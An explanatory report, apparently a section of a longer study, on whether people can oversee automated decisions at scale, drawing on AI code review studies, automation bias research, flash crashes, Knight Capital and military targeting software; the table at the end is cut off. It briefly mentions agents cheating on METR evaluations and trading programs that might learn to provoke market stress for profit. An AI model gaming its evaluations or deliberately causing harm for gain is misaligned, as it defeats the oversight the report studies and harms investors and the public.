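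An agency cannot count on repeated attempts to even out a model's errors. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same pattern held for benefit claims, thousands of copies of one model could all mishandle the same kind of claim.

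Unreliable agents are also slower in practice, because they have to wait for people. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If an agent gets stuck at six in the evening and the researcher returns at nine the next morning, the task takes 15 hours longer.

### Steps that software cannot shorten

METR's testing shows how much other steps can slow a process. METR runs about a thousand attempts to test one model, which in theory should take about a day. It says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people check any run in which the agent may have cheated.

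Many government decisions also have to wait for something outside the office. An inspector has to visit a building, a laboratory has to grow a bacterial culture, or residents may have a legal right to object before a decision takes effect. Suppose a licence takes 90 days, with 60 for a notice period, 20 for waiting for documents and 10 for an official's work. Software that did the official's part in ten minutes would only reduce the total to about 80 days.

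But notice periods for different cases can run at the same time, so they delay each decision without limiting the number of decisions. An agency with that software could send 10,000 notices in one morning, and all 10,000 decisions could take effect 60 days later. Its staff would have two months to catch mistakes, but they would have 10,000 files to check.

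## Can people supervise more decisions than they have time to examine?

An agency that wants people to examine every decision needs enough people to do it. On each working day, it has to meet this capacity condition:

*decisions × minutes of review per decision ≤ reviewers × minutes each reviewer has available*

Suppose the agency's software decides 10,000 cases a day and a proper review takes six minutes. The reviews take 60,000 minutes, so the agency needs 125 reviewers who each work eight hours without a break. If the software then decides 100,000 cases a day and the agency hires no more reviewers, each case gets 36 seconds. A reviewer who reads at the average speed Brysbaert reports could read about 143 words of the file in that time, and would have no time left to think about them.

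The agency would need 1,250 reviewers to get back to six minutes a case. If it can't pay for them, it can let cases pile up, which wastes most of the software's speed, or have people review only some of them. It can also limit how much the software does before a person steps in, as many organisations still do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

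The condition does not depend on how long the software takes to decide each case. Software that took a week over each case but finished 10,000 a day would still need 125 reviewers. The condition is only a minimum, because a reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an error.

### A company that ran out of reviewers

Software companies already have this problem, because AI now writes much of their code. A developer who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges the change into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

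Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person wrote comments on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Meanwhile, the share that AI review tools covered rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

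Since the total had tripled, people were actually reviewing more than twice as many changes as before. They worked harder and still fell behind.

The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch, or perhaps human review had never caught many serious ones. Faults may also have gone undetected, because He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

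Other studies disagree about how common unreviewed AI code is. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. Part of the difference may be that the second study calculated a rate for each project first, which kept the busiest projects from dominating the result. Among projects that skipped reviews, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. These projects seem to have focused their reviews on the riskier changes.

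A few very productive people may account for much of the unreviewed work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with a particularly low review rate, the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents came into use, and later fell below 30 per cent.

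The company that He and colleagues studied shows how an organisation may behave when it produces changes faster than people can review them. Its managers kept production high, let software do much of the checking and eventually let some changes be approved automatically. This supports the claim that people cannot check each decision, and makes the first half of the delegation premise more plausible. But the managers always had the power to slow production.

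The flat quality measures are much weaker evidence about government. Developers can often reverse a bad change quickly, and they have a reason to do so when their own product stops working. A claimant wrongly refused by software may not know about the error, so a ministry that counted reversed decisions would miss the errors affecting people who did not appeal. The measures also came from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

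### Why more time would not be enough

With 125 reviewers and 10,000 cases a day, each reviewer sees 80. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, a reviewer sees more than one error a day. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, that falls to about one every two and a half working weeks. As the software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to find but find it harder to keep looking for them.

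*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who watches over a fleet of driverless vehicles. The job may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. When a system works reliably, according to the paper, it is even rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Rest breaks might help with boredom, but errors would be just as rare, and people would have less time to examine decisions.

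Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder and cause people's skills to decline. Green (2021), in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", applies her argument to public agencies. An agency usually buys software because it outperforms the staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to check the software's work. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one, so the reviewers end up with a harder job than before.

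The loss of skill is plausible, but much of the discussion of language models rests on opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, for instance, cites viewpoint and survey papers when it warns that trainees may accept an answer too early. A ministry could measure the loss directly by having experienced reviewers decide some cases without the software each year and comparing their results.

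A person can also approve a decision without understanding it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood the subject well but learned the least. A reviewer who reads a well-written refusal letter might feel sure of the case without opening the applicant's file. An officer with seconds to approve a military target may have no chance to look further.

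### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Experiments on automation bias have produced very different results. In one that found a large effect, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

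The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts judged whether tissue samples were above or below a threshold for tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times (about 7 per cent) and a wrong judgement to a correct one 29 times.

These figures overstate the difference, because the 7 per cent counts every assessment, including those in which the AI was right. On the same basis, wrong suggestions would have caused errors in about 18 per cent of the 40 later mammograms for inexperienced radiologists and 11 per cent for very experienced ones. The mammogram study also used wrong advice in nearly a third of those cases, far more than a well-tested system should give.

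Only the tissue study directly examined time pressure. Experts under time pressure did not accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their errors were larger. If other reviewers behave similarly, an agency that tracked only the number of mistakes could miss the harm from rushing. However, the sample was too small for more than a descriptive comparison, and the study offers little evidence about reviewers who have 36 seconds for a whole file.

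People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at the military academy at West Point in an identification task. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem when the software gives no warning, which is the mistake someone reviewing thousands of routine approvals is most likely to make.

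Motivation probably explains some of the variation in automation bias between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants had no stake in the result and a reason to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work from their own field. That is encouraging for agencies with skilled reviewers, though a reviewer with a daily quota also has a reason to finish quickly.

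The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if doing so took extra work. Many offices create the same incentive by letting staff accept the software's decision with one click but requiring a written explanation to overrule it.

Few of these experiments used language models. One that did, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a language model's fluent, confident style might worsen automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

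### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all 41 assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

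An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help. Green cites evidence that US judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which raises the number of people in jail. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies defines "meaningful" involvement. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

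Green also complains that these policies make poor software seem safe and leave junior staff to take the blame. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to use the system.

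A judge who overrules a risk score usually has more than 36 seconds to consider it. Much of Green's evidence therefore concerns poor judgement, which an agency can't fix by hiring more reviewers or slowing its software. His argument casts more doubt on individual review, but it also suggests that speed is a less important cause of its failures.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Combining them hurt performance when the AI was better alone and helped when the people were. On this evidence, an agency that buys more accurate software may benefit less from its human reviewers, or even lose accuracy by keeping them.

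Average accuracy is a poor test of some reviewers. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrules ten small payments but stops one family from losing its home. The agency's error rate goes up, but the agency may still have been right to employ the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues define the purpose of oversight as reducing risk, so on their view an agency would have to consider the seriousness of errors as well as their number.

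Green himself reports that review worked in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. He calls it an open question how far better design could improve human oversight, but he doubts it could solve the problem completely.

Green also uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement when a particular decision is made. His alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any planned human review will work, and get public approval. Approving a system once takes about the same effort whether it will decide a thousand cases or a million. Green therefore strongly supports the claim that checking each decision fails, but his remedy counts against the supervision premise, which holds only if every other kind of supervision fails too.

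### When review can work

Sterz and colleagues respond to criticism like Green's by setting out four conditions a reviewer must meet to be effective. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of his or her own actions, and want to do the job properly. The reviewer with 36 seconds may have a working "reject" button and fully intend to use it, but cannot know enough about the case. A well-informed reviewer still can't change the outcome if the agency ignores his or her objections.

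Reviewers seem to notice when they have no real influence. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with causing its crash than people who had such a choice. An agency can blame these reviewers when something goes wrong, but that doesn't give it any more control over the system.

The four conditions help diagnose a bad arrangement, but Sterz and colleagues did not test them in an experiment. Later research has only begun to fill this gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that most are short and take place outside people's normal work. Whatever their results, such experiments are a weak guide to how a benefits officer will review cases after a year in the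 job. Legal duties of oversight may also need revision for AI agents, since *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the EU's AI Act poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

*Trusting the Tool* cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. A benefits system, for example, might show the payslip it used next to the income it calculated, so that a reviewer could quickly compare them. This would make review quicker and better, as long as the system had used the right payslip.

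Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. If an official needs 30 minutes to decide a case alone, 10,000 cases a day would require 625 people instead of 125.

The obvious solution is to send people only the cases that need them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three experts to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistakes they expected the AI to make.

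Software can do some of this sorting. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software gives a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed probability, such as 95 per cent, of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the decision takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made people and software together more accurate on certain tasks.

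How much work the sorting saves depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the second 29.6 per cent. With 10,000 cases a day at six minutes each, the first would need 49 reviewers and the second 37. An agency that compared only the systems' accuracy would not know how many people to hire. Most public decisions would also need a much higher target than 76 per cent, and probably more review.

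Sorting fails when the software is wrong but gives only one answer, because nobody reviews the case. The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases, so the errors could fall mostly on one unusual group, such as people with two part-time jobs. The reviewers would never learn of this pattern from the cases they received, so the agency would still need appeals or sampling.

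## What happened in financial markets when trading became faster than people?

Exchanges stopped relying on people to approve each trade long before governments had AI agents. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. By May 2010, they did about a third of the trading in the main US share-index future. Markets are therefore the longest-running test of machine decisions made too fast for people to check, and exchanges keep unusually exact records.

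### The crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 pm in New York, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

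At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts on an earlier occasion, when it sold partly by hand.

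High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began selling them at 2:41. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, passing them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

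At 2:45:28, a circuit breaker in CME's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. CME's chairman told a Senate committee that the price had just fallen 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second (Duffy, 2010). Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. The E-mini rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

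The regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. This timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, because low prices might have drawn buyers back anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

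Many individual shares did worse after the pause than before it. Trading firms' own automatic limits stopped their programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm could lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. ForexLive (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late, or more. Many firms withdrew. Some went back to trading by hand but could handle only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

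With so few buyers left, some trades went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms never expected anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. CME's pause had halted E-mini trading for everyone at the same time, whereas each firm that paused on its own protected itself but left everyone else with one fewer buyer.

Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body agreed to cancel every trade made at a price at least 60 per cent away from the security's price at 2:40. This covered more than 20,000 trades. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss, because the trade was within the 60 per cent limit.

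### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with account-level records of E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. They classed 16 of the 15,422 accounts active on 6 May as high-frequency traders. In a 2014 revision, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The 16 accounts together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. They made the fall worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could, which moved the price to the next level.

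In the version later published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko and colleagues claim more narrowly that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise fast software by watching for odd behaviour, because the programs were behaving as they did every day. The harm came from their combination with a carelessly set selling program and a shortage of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 version that other researchers are unlikely ever to check the result, because the records are confidential.

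The regulators' staff took nearly five months to publish their full explanation. CME's software stopped trading in the E-mini without one, because its rule responded to the price and did not depend on who was selling or why. Wiener objected that fail-safe devices do little against unrecognised dangers. A limit on the outcome partly answers that objection, as long as the harm appears in a number that software can measure.

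### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to an update of the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched that function back on.

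The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares without retesting the function. So when the market opened at 9:30, the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

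Knight had its first warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, raise an alarm or stop any orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to make the same error.

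Knight's staff missed the response window mainly because they took too long to understand the problem. They noticed it almost at once but did not know its source, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so stopping the system before investigating would have saved most of the money. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would also have done this, without anyone watching.

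Speed made the error far more expensive, but people had created the conditions for it over nine years. The case is also a warning about the oversight of institutions that Green recommends. A rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule, more than a year after the loss.

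### Crashes that last less than a second

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, but some price crashes are over before anyone could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched price records accurate to the millisecond. According to Gizmodo, they counted a crash or spike when a share's price moved the same way at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. These events became more frequent at durations too short for people to react, so the researchers concluded that the market shifts abruptly into an "all-machine phase".

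Critics dispute that explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined the four most volatile months of 2006–2011 and blamed US trading rules. The rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a large order could use up the best offers on one exchange and then trade at much worse prices while better ones remained elsewhere. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018) studied 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. About 60 per cent contained a single order that alone moved the price by 0.5 per cent, and a person could have placed such an order.

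If the critics are right, many of these events can be explained without any special machine behaviour. But nobody can step in during a half-second crash, whoever starts it, so the events still support the claim that people cannot check each decision. They are much weaker evidence that people have lost control of the market. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) notes that about a dozen of these events still occurred each day, but that each directly affects one share and moves its price less than a larger crash would.

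The trading races that Aquilina and colleagues measured in millionths of a second do a different kind of harm, by raising investors' cost of trading. In the 2022 version of their study, they estimated that races made up about a fifth of trading volume and that ending them would cut this cost by 17 per cent. Their data covered about nine weeks of 2015 on the London Stock Exchange, so their worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year is an extrapolation. One of them, the economist Eric Budish, has proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, in which arriving a millionth of a second earlier would seldom matter. Exchanges could remove much of the advantage of speed by adopting such a rule, but most have chosen not to.

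### How well do trading halts work?

Within weeks of the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced trading pauses in individual shares, and price bands later replaced them. A band is set around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and trades outside it cannot take place. For most large companies, it extends 5 per cent above and below that average for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

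A separate rule halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

The price bands that trigger trading pauses worked badly on 24 August 2015. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. The prices of many of the funds had fallen far below the value of the shares they owned, and repeated pauses made it harder for traders to bring the prices back into line.

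The market-wide halts have a better record. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. The MWCB Working Group, which exchanges and other firms set up to review the rule, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm and that the limits were appropriate. But it could not observe what would have happened without the halts, and the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. The falls came from frightening news that people needed time to absorb, so March 2020 provides little evidence about whether the halts would contain a crash started by software. In April 2025, the S&P 500 lost about a tenth of its value in two days after the US announced new tariffs, but neither day's fall reached the 7 per cent needed to trigger a halt.

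Shorter trading pauses are more common. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reports several ten-second halts in one evening. CME said the halts had prevented larger falls, but this was the exchange's own assessment.

Exchanges designed these rules for simpler programs, and ones that learn from the market may be harder to contain. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also warned that they might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. Investigators already struggle to explain crashes that involve simpler software. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (2022) notes that the official inquiry into a sudden price swing in US government bonds in October 2014 found no clear single cause.

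### Would this work in government?

People no longer supervise individual trades, but they still control the rules under which programs trade. They can set price limits, fine a broker or close an exchange. Halts, cancellations and penalties have contained much of the harm that nobody could prevent trade by trade, which counts against the premise that people must supervise each decision to stay in control.

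But regulators had advantages that a government would not always have. A bad trade moves a price that everyone can see within seconds, but no such number changes when an agency wrongly refuses a disability claim. Pausing the E-mini for five seconds did almost no harm, whereas a ministry that paused its pension payments for a week would cause hardship. The exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades the same evening because a trade is only a record of who owes what to whom. An agency can correct a tax bill in much the same way, but it cannot give back a night that someone has spent in jail.

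The regulators were also separate from the firms they supervised. A ministry that runs its own software may have to stop a system on which its own budget and reputation depend, unless a court or an independent auditor can force it to. Knight lost its own money within the hour, which gives other brokers a strong reason to be careful, but a similar mistake by a benefits office would hurt claimants before it hurt the office.

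Markets offer some support for the delegation premise too. The firms that went back to manual trading on 6 May 2010 still had experienced traders and the legal right to use them, but not enough of them to handle the volume. Those firms could get by without trading some shares for 20 minutes, but a benefits office that had to return to manual work with a tenth of its former staff could not keep nine-tenths of its claimants waiting for long.

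## Does the speed of war push people out of decisions on the use of force?

A navy that decides too slowly can lose a ship to a faster enemy, a risk that a benefits office doesn't run when it takes an extra day over each claim. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies at 800 metres a second and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from its target. The crew have about 31 seconds. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a shot, 11 seconds remain to hit the missile. If ten missiles arrive together, the officer has about three seconds for each. For decades, navies have therefore let some defensive weapons fire automatically while a person watches and can stop them.

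War is the strongest case for delegating decisions to AI because the enemy partly determines how much time there is to respond and has every reason to shorten it. A paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that fighting across land, sea, air, space and computer networks is too fast for people to follow unaided. Another INSS paper proposes taking people out of the decision cycle and having them supervise it instead. This would replace a human "in the loop" with a human "on the loop", who would still need enough time to notice a mistake.

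### Flash war and hyperwar

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, warned that machines could start or widen a war by reacting to each other. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) summarises his argument that each side automates to keep up with the other, and their systems then interact in ways that neither side could test beforehand. An accident on one side sets off a response on the other, and the exchange could grow into a "flash war" before anyone understands what started it.

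Scharre compares automated warfare to flash crashes in financial markets, but points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Nobody can pause both armies at once, the way an exchange can halt all trading. A side that pauses alone stops defending itself, and nobody can undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

But researchers have had thousands of small market crashes to study, while the case for flash war rests on an analogy with those crashes. Scharre himself posed the idea as a question on the 80,000 Hours podcast, asking whether there could be something like a flash war.

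"Hyperwar" is a forecast of how armies will normally fight, made by John Allen, a retired US general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company. C4ISRNET (2017), a defence news site, reported on the article in which they set it out. The American Security Project, a think tank, quotes them defining it as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop. In an extract from their work in the magazine FORCE India, people give broad instructions, and machines plan the operation, carry it out and adapt it. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) expected this to eventually minimise human control over most decisions. They still urged the United States to adopt safer and more explainable AI so that it could keep its lead.

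A commander who gives only broad instructions may still have a good deal of control, by limiting where, when and at what kinds of target the machines may fire. Hyperwar would remove political control only if those limits failed, or if the machines' actions changed the war faster than governments could respond.

Political decisions need not be made at the speed of battle. A ship has to stop an incoming missile within seconds, but its government can take longer to decide whether to bomb the country that fired it. Retaliation can usually wait if the forces that would carry it out can survive the first attack, as missile submarines are meant to. An intercontinental missile also takes about half an hour to arrive, however quickly a computer ordered the launch. Flash war is more plausible where weapons act almost at once, as in attacks on computer networks, or where opposing drones operate close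 together.

This objection holds only if governments keep defence separate from retaliation. If software is also allowed to strike the launcher, leaders could learn of the clash after people on both sides have died. They would still have the authority to stop, but public demand for revenge might make stopping much harder.

### One minute or several

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

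Ten days later, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in this war the enemy made nine ballistic-missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile would still have made about two mistakes.

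The Patriot crew reasonably feared waiting, because a real missile could have killed them. But even in this kind of decision, where the case for automation is strongest, they would have done better to use more of the minute they had.

People had more time to decide during three false alarms of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, US warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles and called off the alarm within minutes. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused the warning system to show changing numbers of attacking missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no missiles.

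On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to report to his superiors. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so a wrong report from him would not necessarily have caused a war, but it would have left his superiors falsely believing that the United States had attacked, with less time to decide how to respond.

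Besides time, the officers in 1979 and 1980 had a second source of information, and Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had neither a working link to the wider air-defence network nor any identification signal from the Tornado. More time might have helped them less than a second radar picture. The false alarms also do not show how often people would catch such an error, since few people might have survived a failure to record it.

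People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. The crew had about seven minutes from the airliner's take-off to decide whether to fire. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

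### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Targeting software looks for things to attack, so its users usually have more choice about how fast to go than users of air defence software, which reacts to something already approaching. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* notes that Israel has used targeting software for years, including Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day.

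The best-known figure for approval time is about 20 seconds per target. It comes from one of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who were the sources for an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972* and the website Local Call. He said he used that time mainly to check that the target was a man. The sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, which would mean up to 3,700 people.

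The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. No outside body has published records that would settle the dispute. The 20-second figure comes from testimony about how some officers worked and is not an average for the campaign.

If the testimony is right, lack of time explains the 20-second reviews less well than it seems to. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in just over three weeks. An army at war might find that too slow, but its commanders would have chosen the faster pace themselves, without an incoming missile forcing it on them.

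### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The main US targeting software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. The user picks one, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Language models, which until the campaign began were Anthropic's Claude, help users query the data and look for patterns.

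The number of targets is better documented than the time people spent on them.

| Time since the war began | Targets struck | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
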